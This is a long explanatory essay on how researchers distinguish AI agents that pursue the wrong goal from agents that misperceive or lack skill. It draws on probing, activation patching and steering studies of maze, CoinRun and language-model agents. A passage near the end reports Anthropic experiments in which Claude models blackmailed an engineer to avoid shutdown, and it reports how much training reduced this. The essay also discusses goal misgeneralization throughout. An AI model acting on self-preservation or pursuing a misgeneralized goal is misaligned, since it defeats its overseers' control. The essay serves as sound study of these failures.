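The dot means we multiply matching entries and add the results. The agent goes to whichever object has the highest value. Weighted sums of features are a standard way to describe what someone wants, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of how economists and AI researchers infer preferences from choices. Here the weights apply to the features as the agent perceives them.

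Agent A values gems and sees correctly, so its weights are w = (0, 1) and its P leaves every object unchanged. Agent B values coins but sees coins as gems and gems as coins, so its weights are w = (1, 0) and its P swaps the two entries.

| Object | A's percept | A's score | B's percept | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Gem (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
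| Pile of two coins and three gems (2, 3) | (2, 3) | 3 | (3, 2) | 3 |

If the designers wanted an agent that collects coins, Agent A has the wrong goal, while Agent B has the right goal and faulty perception. But both go to the gem, and they would make the same choice given any other pile of coins and gems.

### Every distortion has matching values

The swap is one case of a general rule. Take any invertible matrix M, which means that another matrix, M⁻¹, undoes its effect. Replace the agent's perception P with MP, and replace its weights w with M⁻ᵀw, where M⁻ᵀ is M⁻¹ with its rows and columns exchanged. The new score is:

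(M⁻ᵀw) · (MPx) = wᵀM⁻¹MPx = wᵀPx = w · (Px)

M⁻¹ and M cancel, so every object keeps its old score. No matter how M distorts the agent's perception, some set of values exactly compensates for the distortion.

For example, Agent C sees gems correctly but sees every coin as a coin with a gem attached, (1, 1). It dislikes coins as much as it likes gems, so its weights are (−1, 1). A coin scores −1 + 1 = 0 and a gem scores 1, as before. All three agents make the same choices, even though Agent A is indifferent to coins, Agent B likes them and Agent C dislikes them.

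Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved a converse for the last step of a neural network, which computes output scores as weighted sums of the final activations. If two networks have the same number of final activations and give the same scores for every input, then exactly one invertible matrix converts the first network's final activations into the second's, and the weights differ by the change that compensates for this conversion.

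The theorem requires the activations to vary in every dimension and the scores, taken together, to depend on every dimension. A single score for how much the agent wants an object doesn't meet the second condition. For example, an agent that valued gems and couldn't see coins would also give a coin 0 and a gem 1, but no matrix could recover Agent A's percepts from this agent's, because this agent's percepts contain no information about coins.

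A probe might not expose Agent B's mistake. If a researcher trained a probe on objects labeled with their true names, it would learn that B's second entry is high when a coin is present. The researcher would naturally label that entry "coin" and conclude that B sees correctly and values gems. Lee and Kondor point out that a probe for one network can be converted into a probe for an equivalent network, with both probes giving the same score on any given input.

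### Other uses of the same percept

We can separate misperceiving from misvaluing if the agent uses its percepts for a second purpose. Suppose that coins are solid and block the agent's way, but the agent can pass through gems. The agent now needs a second score, u · (Px), to decide which objects to steer around. An agent that sees correctly should use u = (1, 0).

| Agent | Weights for seeking | Weights for steering around | What it does |
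|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | Seeks gems and steers around coins |
| B, with A's steering weights | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Seeks gems, but bumps into coins and makes detours around gems in its path |
| B, with adjusted steering weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Seeks gems and steers around coins |

Agent A steers around coins, so it can evidently detect them. If the designers wanted it to seek coins, it errs only in what it seeks, so it misvalues. The agent in the second row is wrong about coins both when it seeks and when it steers. One fault in its perception explains both errors, so it misperceives.

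The agent in the third row also has swapped percepts, but both sets of weights compensate for the swap, so it never acts as if a coin were a gem. It is Agent A with its two entries stored in the opposite order, and the only reason to say that it "sees coins as gems" is that we called the first entry "coin". Because the two scores together depend on both entries, Lee and Kondor's theorem implies that any agent with two-entry percepts that gives the same two scores as Agent A must be Agent A in a different internal code.

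Real agents may fall in between. If an agent used a percept in ten ways, and nine of them correctly treated an object as a coin, we would naturally attribute the error to the tenth. But this assumes that the right explanation is the one that posits the fewest faults, a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Training adjusts all of an agent's weights to fit whatever percepts it has, so the agent will probably learn to compensate fully for any distortion present from the start. Errors that affect many uses of a percept at once are more likely to come from a change after training, such as the upside-down view that left the spheres agent stuck. An agent can't compensate for information that its perception loses, as in the maze agents that ignored a colour channel. If two objects produce the same percept, the agent can't tell them apart, whatever its weights.

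### Fixing the goal to find the beliefs

Another way to choose between the explanations is to find out independently what the agent wants or believes. Rawat and Rust show how much behaviour alone leaves undetermined. In a problem with 10 situations and 4 possible actions in each, a complete record of behaviour gives 10 × 3 = 30 independent numbers. By their count, a full account of the agent's patience, rewards and beliefs requires 1 + 30 + 400 = 431. But if researchers already know the reward, they can sometimes work out the beliefs. One team assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game when they serve, and restricted the form their beliefs could take. The team could then infer what the players believe about how serve direction affects their chances.

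An agent that follows instructions makes this easier, since the experimenter can choose its goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent of this kind reveals its model of the world. Their method gives the agent a choice between two goals that it can't pursue together. The agent's first move shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and many such choices give estimates of how likely each action is to have each result.

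The accuracy depends on *n*, the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ, the most by which its success rate falls short of the best possible rate, as a fraction of that rate. For an action that works with probability P, the error is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, *n* is 51 and the agent is perfect (δ = 0), the estimate is within √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1 of the true probability. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the bound rises to about 0.14. The method provides no information for an agent that is competent only at goals it can achieve with its next action.

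This result has limited use for classifying failures. It applies only to goals the agent pursues competently, and it guarantees that the agent's model is nearly right for those goals. An agent that mistook coins for gems would fail when told to fetch a coin, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to it, although the failure would suggest misperception. The CoinRun agent doesn't take instructions.

### Right answers, wrong actions

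Researchers can test whether a language model misperceives its situation by asking it questions. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, studied "System One" models, which choose an agent's next action from a list in a single pass, without writing any reasoning. They tested 17 fast systems, most of which were System One models, and compared them with a reasoning model, GPT-6.1. The 19,663 test situations came from sources such as simulated households, customer service and web navigation. In each situation, they asked the model what to do next and, separately, factual questions such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying.

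For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions occurred in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. GPT-6.1 had the highest share, 85%, though it made the fewest wrong choices. When these systems got at least one fact wrong, they still chose a right action 62% to 70% of the time.

Correct answers are evidence against misperception only if the questions cover what the model needs to know to make the decision. Suppose an agent has to put an apple in the fridge, and the questions are whether it is holding the apple and whether its last action worked. The right action also depends on where the fridge is, and a model could answer both questions correctly without knowing that. Li and colleagues therefore propose a check that doesn't involve the model. They group situations with the same correct answers and check whether one action would be right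 in every situation in the group.

They then generated situations that pass this check. Some models answered every question correctly and chose perfectly when given only the facts, but their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to extract the facts from the history and choose an action in a single step. When a short program combined the models' own answers, 96% to 100% of the resulting actions were right. These models had the information and could apply the rule, but failed to combine the two. In the formula's terms, an agent can have the correct P and w and still miscalculate w · (Px).

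In the simulated households, the models often lacked the next step of the plan. Giving one model its next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while no set of facts raised it by more than 5.

Li and colleagues stress that these results do not show what the model computes internally. A model answers each question separately, so it might form an accurate percept when asked about the apple and a different one when choosing what to do. The shared-use test relies on the assumption that both tasks use the same percept, which only evidence from inside the model could confirm.

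### The map inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues looked for such evidence in GPT-OSS-20B, the language model they tested in text mazes. They asked whether its wrong moves would make sense in the maze as the model represented it.

They recorded activations just before the model began to reason and trained a probe on them. Given a square's coordinates, the probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Repeating this for every square produced a map of the whole maze. A probe with a hidden layer got about 70% of squares right. In 11-by-11 mazes it got 75.7% right, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The information therefore seems to be stored non-linearly, but a more flexible probe can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

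The researchers then calculated the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on its decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. This share ranged from 37.4% in mazes with the most walls to 88.4% in mazes with few walls. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of the failures may come from inaccurate maps rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

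The decoded maps warrant caution. They are blurred, and the probe often marks several neighbouring squares as the agent or the goal. The model also apparently had information about the maze that the probe missed, since its moves fit the real maze better than the decoded map. Averaged over the maze sizes, about 87% of moves were optimal in the real maze, compared with 82.5% on the map. Of the moves that were wrong on the map, 61% were right in the real maze for the largest mazes and 87% for the smallest.

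Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model plans using several possible positions. When they allowed three or more candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the maps accounted for more moves than the real maze did. But each extra candidate also gives a move another chance to count as optimal. The 57.9% figure has a similar problem. Some mistakes would fit even an unrelated map, because two of the four possible moves in an open grid usually bring the agent closer to the goal.

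Activation patching gave little support to the idea that the decoded map guides the model. The researchers moved the agent or the goal in a 7-by-7 maze and patched activations between the two versions. Patching one layer at a time didn't change the chosen move in any of 456 runs, even when they patched the text positions that the probe had read. Patching all the layers at once did change the move, but replacing every layer's activations for the maze text is close to showing the model the other maze, so this result doesn't show which activations represent the goal's position.

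An inaccurate map also doesn't obviously explain why the model picked up useless keys. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in identical mazes without the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. That association might act like a weight on keys in the model's goal, or like a false belief that the key will be needed.

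### Beliefs, preferences and the step between them

Some of the same researchers examined this model again in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They divide a decision into a belief about the current situation, preferences among outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into an action. They estimate the belief with probes and infer the preferences from the model's choices, describing the value of a situation as θ · φ, where φ is a list of features taken from the model's activations and θ is a list of weights.

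This is the same kind of formula as w · (Px), but the researchers measure φ, so they can't freely offset a distortion in perception with a change in values. This helps only if the model chooses using the features they measure.

Okcu and colleagues' main measure, the belief-action gap, is the value an agent loses by not taking the best action according to its own beliefs. Suppose an agent values reaching a goal at 1 and thinks there is a 60% chance that the goal is on the left and a 40% chance that it is on the right. The agent can expect 0.6 from going left but only 0.4 from going right, so if it goes right, the gap is 0.2. If it knew where the goal was, it could expect 1, which is 0.4 more than it can expect from going left. Okcu and colleagues count this difference separately, as the value of perfect information.

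They measured both quantities over 3,194 decisions in a maze with a key and a locked door, comparing moves the model had to make immediately with moves it made after reasoning. With reasoning, the model's actions became more consistent with its decoded beliefs, and the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268. The value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314 because the decoded beliefs became less certain.

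The inferred preferences correctly predicted 45.2% of new moves after the model reasoned and only 29.2% before, while random guessing among four moves would get 25%. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of what the model preferred. Three examples provide more direct evidence. In each, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues could redirect the model's choice by transplanting written reasoning from another decision, but editing its activations gave them only limited control.

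### Where a false belief belongs

Suppose an agent wants to reach the goal square but, like the mistaken coin-seeker, is wrong about where the square is, and walks to a square one column to its left. Arghal and colleagues would attribute the error to the agent's map rather than its goal.

An agent can use the same belief about where something is to pursue many goals. If someone told this agent to avoid the goal square, it would steer around the wrong square. If they told it to fetch something from beside the goal, it would look one column too far left. The false belief would stay the same when the goal changed, so it makes sense to count it as part of the agent's competence.

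Other researchers divide the failures differently. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* interprets capability failure as a problem with how competently an agent carries out its targets, and goal failure as a problem with whether those targets are valid. On that reading, choosing the wrong square as a target would be a goal failure, even if a false belief caused it. Bellot and colleagues count more as belief. Their "world model" includes how reward depends on the state of the world, so an agent that was wrong about what brings reward would have a false belief.

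The shared-use test gives a reasonable answer when the agent uses the belief for several purposes. If the agent stores the goal's position only to walk there, the test can't give an answer, because "the agent wants the goal square and thinks it is at this location" and "the agent wants to be at this location" describe the same activations with the same effects.

People routinely make such distinctions when they watch others. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models how observers jointly infer what someone believes, wants and can see. On this account, "goal failure" and "capability failure" have to cover at least three possible sources of failure (beliefs, desires and perception), and a fourth if the agent can also fail to act on what it believes and wants.

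### Goals about things an agent can only infer

In Agents A and B, the weights apply to percepts. But people usually care about the things themselves. Someone who wants their friends to be happy wouldn't be satisfied with friends who only looked happy. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that this makes it difficult to say what an agent's goal is.

Wentworth considers an ideal agent that chooses whatever action has the highest expected value according to its model of the world. Most of the variables in that model, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, are latent, meaning the agent infers them from its senses and doesn't observe them directly. The agent's values depend on the true state of these variables, but it can act only on its estimates. The pointers problem is to find what in the world, if anything, each variable corresponds to, and to say what "corresponds"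 means.

In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI learns a person's values by showing the person pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures show mass graves, but doesn't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI infers that the person wants to keep mass killings out of the news, because it mistakes what affects the person's estimate of a world for what the person cares about.

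Wentworth concludes that an agent's behaviour leaves its values severely underdetermined, even if the agent has no biases. Behaviour depends only on the agent's estimates, so it can't show how the agent would value the true state of the world where an estimate is wrong. It also can't show how the agent values things its choices don't affect, such as the happiness of people it will never meet.

The same problem arises for Agent B. Its weights favour whatever makes its first entry high, and in its world gems do that. This is a perceptual mistake only if the entry represents coins. The number in the entry can't establish that alone, but the agent's other uses of the entry may support it. Its training or surroundings may also support it, on theories in which history or the environment helps determine what a goal is about.

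Some variables in a goal may refer to nothing real. Wentworth imagines a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy, rather than just wanting to believe they are. This person might leave out food for ghosts every night and be very good at choosing and preparing it. Their mistake is a false belief about what exists, which would normally count against their competence. But correcting the belief would also change the goal, by leaving it with no object.

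## Policies made of rules of thumb, with no separable objective

A policy for CoinRun could consist of three rules: press right, jump at a gap, and jump when an enemy is close. It would run past a misplaced coin just as the trained agent does, but it would store no destination and nothing about coins. One could argue that such a policy can't have a goal failure at all:

1. A goal failure is the competent pursuit of a goal other than the intended one, so it requires a goal.
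2. An agent has a goal only if it has a separable objective, an internal variable that sets what it pursues.
3. A policy made of local rules has no separable objective.
4. Therefore, the failures of such a policy are not goal failures.

Running past the coin would hardly be a capability failure either, since the policy clears every obstacle. If the trained CoinRun agent follows rules of thumb with no separable objective, then the standard example of goal failure isn't a goal failure.

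### Two meanings of "goal"

Neither published definition requires the agent to have an internal goal, so Premise 1 fits both only if a goal is something an observer ascribes to the agent. Langosco and colleagues add that goal misgeneralization can occur even when the trained model does not run its own optimisation process (mesa-optimization).

Premise 2 uses "goal" in a different sense from premise 1. If the word has its behavioural meaning throughout, premise 2 is false. If it means an internal variable throughout, premise 1 no longer describes what these researchers call goal failure. The argument therefore shows that applying the label is not evidence of an objective inside the agent, but not that the researchers have misapplied it.

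Someone could still prefer the stricter meaning and conclude that the published definitions are too loose. Premise 3 then needs support, because some policies made of local rules do have a separable objective. Here are two versions of the CoinRun rules that behave identically in training:

| | Stored direction | Direction written into each rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for open ground | Press *d* | Press right |
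| Rule for gaps | If there is a gap towards *d*, jump towards *d* | If there is a gap to the right, jump right |
| Edit | Change *d* from right to left | Change the first rule to "press left" |
| Result | Runs left and clears gaps | Runs left and falls into the first gap |

The first version has a separable objective, even though it has no plan or representation of where it is going. The second does not, because the same edit damages its competence. The coin was always to the right in training, so both versions would have earned the same reward. We could not tell which version the trained agent resembles just from knowing that it follows rules of thumb.

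### Goals as influences that depend on context

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope reject the view behind premise 2. In their 2022 online essay *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, they propose that a person's values consist of many "shards". Each shard is an influence on action that past rewards have strengthened and that particular situations activate.

Their example is a baby who tastes juice and finds it rewarding. The brain strengthens whatever led to the taste, which may at first be only a reflex to grab juice that is within reach. As the baby learns more about the world, the same influence can make it more likely to go to where the juice is kept. Different shards become active in different situations and together determine what the person does, so no single variable has to set what the person pursues. This is close to what Carlsmith calls messy goal-directedness.

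In CoinRun, reward would have strengthened both "move right" and "jump at a gap". Nothing in the origin or form of these rules makes one a goal and the other a skill. If the agent would also jump over gaps while heading left, jumping is a skill that can serve several goals. If it jumps only while running right, the two rules may be parts of one habit, and there may be no fact about which part is the goal.

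Under shard theory, the difference between the two failures is also a matter of degree. In a goal failure, the new situation activates influences that work together but steer the agent toward an outcome the designers didn't want. In a capability failure, it activates either no useful influences or influences that obstruct one another. An agent could fail partly in both ways, for example by efficiently pursuing the wrong object until a second influence diverted it.

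If goals depend on context, an agent's target should sometimes change while its competence stays the same, as researchers have reported for a network that looks for cheese in mazes. But an observer who can freely add shards (context-dependent influences on choices) can describe any policy, so shard theory is informative only when a few shards predict many choices.

### Two proxies in one network

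In the CoinRun network of Langosco and colleagues, the critic, which estimates future reward, and the actor, which chooses actions, match different proxies. The two are separate branches on top of shared image-processing layers. When an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the training algorithm makes the actor more likely to repeat it.

In a comparison based on 950 images, the critic's estimates peaked at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. The team also calculated which pixels most affected the estimate and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, though the coin may have had some influence.

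When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the actor always went through it and kept moving right. An actor that sought the states the critic rated highest would have stayed beside the wall or come back to it. The actor's proxy was "move right", and the critic's was the end wall.

The critic's estimate is not a separable objective, even though it helped to shape the actor during training. The estimate is a forecast, and the actor doesn't use it to choose actions, so deleting the critic's branch after training wouldn't change any of the agent's moves. The critic can look like the place where the agent's goal is stored because it produces a single number that rises as the agent approaches a particular spot.

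Langosco and colleagues conclude from the mismatch that an agent could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation. The tests show which way the actor goes when the wall no longer stops it, but they don't settle premise 3, because an actor following either version of the rules in the table above would also have gone through the wall.

### The agent that kept collecting keys

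In another of the team's environments, the agent walks through a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to get reward. The maximum reward is therefore the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. With 5 keys and 10 chests, for example, every key could open a chest, so collecting keys was always useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so with 10 keys and 5 chests, the last 5 keys were useless. The agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. This delayed its reward, which the training method discounts by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a chest opened 200 steps later counts for only about 82% as much (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82).

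Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The game displays the keys the agent already holds in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. This fits the description badly, because pursuing keys it already holds would not add to its collection. The local rule "approach anything that looks like a key" would explain both why the agent collects more keys than it needs and why it pursues the displayed ones. So would a goal of owning keys combined with a mistaken belief that the displayed keys are in the maze.

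### What happens when an outcome loses its value

Psychologists can check more directly whether behaviour depends on its outcome by making a reward unattractive, a method called outcome devaluation. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. Rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food and received another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned food and others ill after they ate the free food. When the rats were next given the lever, which no longer delivered food, those that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free food.

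Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Pressing produced no food during the test, so the rats couldn't learn then that the lever now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had learned about the food. Adams later found that rats with much more practice kept pressing at the usual rate. Their pressing had become a habit, although it had looked the same before the devaluation.

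The surplus keys provide a rough version of this test, because a key loses its value once the agent can open every chest. The agent kept collecting them anyway, which suggests that it wasn't collecting keys to open chests. It could have been following a habit or seeking keys for their own sake, and this test doesn't distinguish between the two. The agent also had no chance to learn that keys could lose their value, whereas the rats had experienced the illness.

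A proper test needs an agent that can learn about an outcome without changing its connections, such as one with a memory. It could work as follows:

1. The agent learns that the left door leads to a red object and the right door to a blue one, both of which bring reward.
2. The experimenter places the agent next to one of the objects, away from the doors, and gives it a penalty for touching that object.
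3. The agent chooses between the doors again, with no reward or penalty for either choice.
4. The experimenter offers it the two objects directly, to check that it now avoids the penalised one.

If the agent still chose the left door in step 3 but avoided the red object in step 4, its choice of door would be a habit. If it switched doors at once, the choice would depend on the current value of what was behind the door. Switching would be better evidence for a separable objective than success at reaching objects, because the experimenter would have changed what the agent pursued without changing its skills.

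Training could spoil the test, because an agent that had practised thousands of such episodes might have just learned the rule "after a penalty for red, take the right door". The experimenter would need combinations of doors and objects that were new to the agent. The CoinRun network can't be tested this way because it has no memory.

Language models are easier to test because the experimenter can tell them that an outcome no longer matters. Arghal and colleagues came close to such a test with text mazes that contained keys but no door. The model sometimes picked up the keys anyway, which could reflect habit, a preference for keys or a failure to notice that there was no door.

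### Coherent preferences

Brown and Young's 108 maze agents each made choices that fit a consistent ranking, even though the tests included some colours and shapes that no agent had trained on. Such consistency might seem to require more than rules of thumb.

Brown and Young used the Elo system, which ranks chess players, to calculate the scores that predicted these choices. The difference between two scores determines the odds that the agent chooses one object over the other. If an agent prefers A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, it should prefer A to C by 6 to 1.

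Brown and Young then tried to predict the preferences from training history alone. Their model represents an agent by 10 numbers, or "latent variables", one for each colour or shape. These numbers determine how much the agent values an object. The model simulates how training on each object would change the numbers, using the same settings for all agents. They fitted it to a larger set of 298 agents. Eight numbers worked as well as ten, although each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters.

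In a simplified version of the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. All values start at zero, and training raises the target object's value to 2 by adding equally to its two features.

| | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After further training on a black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

When the second stage begins, the black cross already has a value of 1 because of its shape, so training adds only 1 more, split between black and cross. Black therefore ends up with less value than if training had started with the black cross. Red keeps its value although it no longer brings reward. Offered a red ring and a black ring, this agent would choose the red one about 62% of the time, since 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.62. If the two stages had come in the opposite order, it would choose the black one about 62% of the time.

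Brown and Young observed all of these effects in their agents. Old values persisted, shared features grew stronger, and new features gained less value when the agent already valued another feature of the target. In their full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. When they fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation.

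A bundle of simple rules could have produced these results, so they don't show that the agents have an internal objective. Suppose one rule pulls an agent towards anything red with strength 1, another pulls it towards crosses with strength 1.5, and so on, and the total pull towards each object sets the odds that the agent goes to it. The agent's choices would fit a set of scores for the objects perfectly, even if each rule had its own machinery for steering and no part of the network compared the objects' values.

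The ranking might measure how easily the agent detects each object rather than how much it prefers it. An agent that went to whichever object it detected most easily would also make coherent choices. This is plausible because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that some maze agents apparently ignored an entire colour channel. They also found that agents trained with different random seeds could have opposite preferences. Brown and Young trained each of their agents with a single seed, though they think the many related training histories partly make up for this.

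The latent variables are part of Brown and Young's model of the agents, and nobody has yet found them in the networks. Ten numbers can summarise an agent's choices even if its network doesn't store them. A researcher could search for a pattern of activations that matches the value of red, reduce it, and test whether the agent pursues red objects less while navigating as well as before. That result would be evidence for a separable objective that the scores alone can't provide.

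### Errors that repeat

Hägele and colleagues also focus on consistency in their study of language models. They call the repeated part of a model's error bias and the variable part variance, and they describe failures dominated by bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. But a steady misperception also produces bias. An agent that always perceives the goal one column too far to the left repeats the same mistake as an agent that always wants to be in that column.

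A fixed lack of skill produces bias too, as their coding experiment makes clear. There, the model's program either passes or fails each of a set of automatic tests, and the error is the squared distance from passing. If the model passes a given test with probability *p*, then:

error = 1 − *p*

bias² = (1 − *p*)²

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

The share of the error due to variance, which Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence, is therefore *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*. A model that passes the test in 10% of attempts has an incoherence of 0.1, and one that passes in 90% has 0.9. A model that can never pass and a model that deliberately fails every time both have an incoherence of 0, so the measure can't distinguish incompetence from a wrong goal on a single test.

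Across many tests, incoherence does provide information about reliability. Suppose two models each pass half of the tests on average. The first always passes the same half, so its incoherence is 0, while the second passes every test half the time, so its incoherence is 0.5. Hägele and colleagues found that longer attempts at the same task were more incoherent than shorter ones, even though the average scores were similar.

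Rules of thumb can produce either bias or variance. The three-rule CoinRun policy would make the same error every time it played the same level, so its error would be pure bias, even if it had no objective. If a policy's rules conflicted and chance determined which one it followed, its errors would include variance. The measure helps to predict whether a failure will recur, which matters for safety, but it doesn't show whether the system has a goal.

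### How widely trained values carry over in language models

If a language model stored its values in one place and used them everywhere, training that changed those values in one situation should also change its behaviour in others. If it had only rules for particular situations, training should change its behaviour only in situations similar to the training examples. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have found both patterns.

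Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test dilemmas fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of examples it fell to about 1%.

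The team then trained a model on a different kind of data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This data produced the same improvement as the larger set with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, where training on test-like dilemmas had helped much less. In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

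Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team is more pessimistic, and writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team now investigates unwanted behaviour in recent models, including which features of the context led to it.

The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training had narrow effects, and their successes show that better training data can have wider ones. Their numbers come from controlled comparisons, but mostly on older models and three types of dilemma. Lindsey's judgement draws on later experience, but it is a general summary and doesn't measure how often training fails to carry over. Together, the assessments suggest that these models can have broad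 values but that developers can't count on producing them.

Even broad effects wouldn't establish a separable objective, because training on advice might have changed either one variable that many behaviours depend on or many separate habits. Some results suggest that behaviour depends on context. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a dilemma had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought, and this difference remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that in situations that safety training doesn't cover, a model relies on what it learned earlier about how AIs behave in stories.

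Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on the same examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. As with Brown and Young's maze agents, what a model pursued in new situations depended on its whole training history, not only the last stage.

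## What has been found inside maze and Sokoban agents

If an agent has a separable objective, editing its activations should make it possible to change what it pursues while leaving its skills intact. The most direct evidence comes from agents that look for cheese in a maze and agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to locate a goal inside a trained network of this kind.

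### A mouse with two destinations

Their network came from Langosco and colleagues, who had trained 15 versions of a simulated mouse to reach a piece of cheese. For the first version, the cheese was always in the top-right square of the maze. For the second, it was somewhere in the top-right 2-by-2 region, and so on up to 15 by 15. When the experimenters later put the cheese elsewhere, the first mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Mice trained with larger regions were more likely to go for the cheese.

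Mini and colleagues mainly studied the mouse trained on the 5-by-5 region. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters to every part of the picture. In training, running to the corner would not have been enough, because the cheese was usually on another square nearby. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes and towards the corner in others. In a few mazes it reached neither.

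To find out what decided this, the team collected 5,239 runs in mazes with a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time on mazes that the team had not used to fit it. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger:

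- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse pursues different goals in different contexts. This fits shard theory, whose co-author Alex Turner supervised the study. The third distance, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, is the most surprising, because a mouse whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly would respond only to the number of steps. However, the evidence for this distance is weak. It is closely correlated with the number of steps from the fork, and leaving it out lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%. When the team fitted the formula to 13 of the networks, it had the expected effect in nine.

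### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Because the filters are the same everywhere, the network's activations form grids, called channels, that roughly preserve the layout of the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose high values sat where the cheese was and moved when the cheese moved.

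They then used activation patching to test whether the network relies on these channels, replacing the activations of all 11 with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, a replacement from a maze with the cheese in the same place should have no effect, even though the walls differ. Across 200 mazes, such a replacement changed the mouse's most likely action at the fork in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the other maze had the cheese in a different place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's actions mostly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

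A second measure gave weaker support. The team averaged the change in the mouse's action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location made a difference only for the 11 tracking channels. But about 70% of their effect (0.88 / 1.26) remained when the cheese had not moved, which is more than one would expect if these channels encoded only its location. Mini and colleagues suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse. An average over every square can also hide a large change at the one square where the mouse has to choose.

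### Steering with one activation

The best-known result came from editing a single activation. Mini and colleagues chose a square in the maze, found the corresponding position in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, and set the activation there to +5.5. They did not retrain the network or change any of the other 32,767 activations in that layer. The mouse often went to the chosen square and ignored the real cheese.

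To measure how well this worked, they took the shortest path from the start to the target and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities that the mouse would make each move along it:

path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

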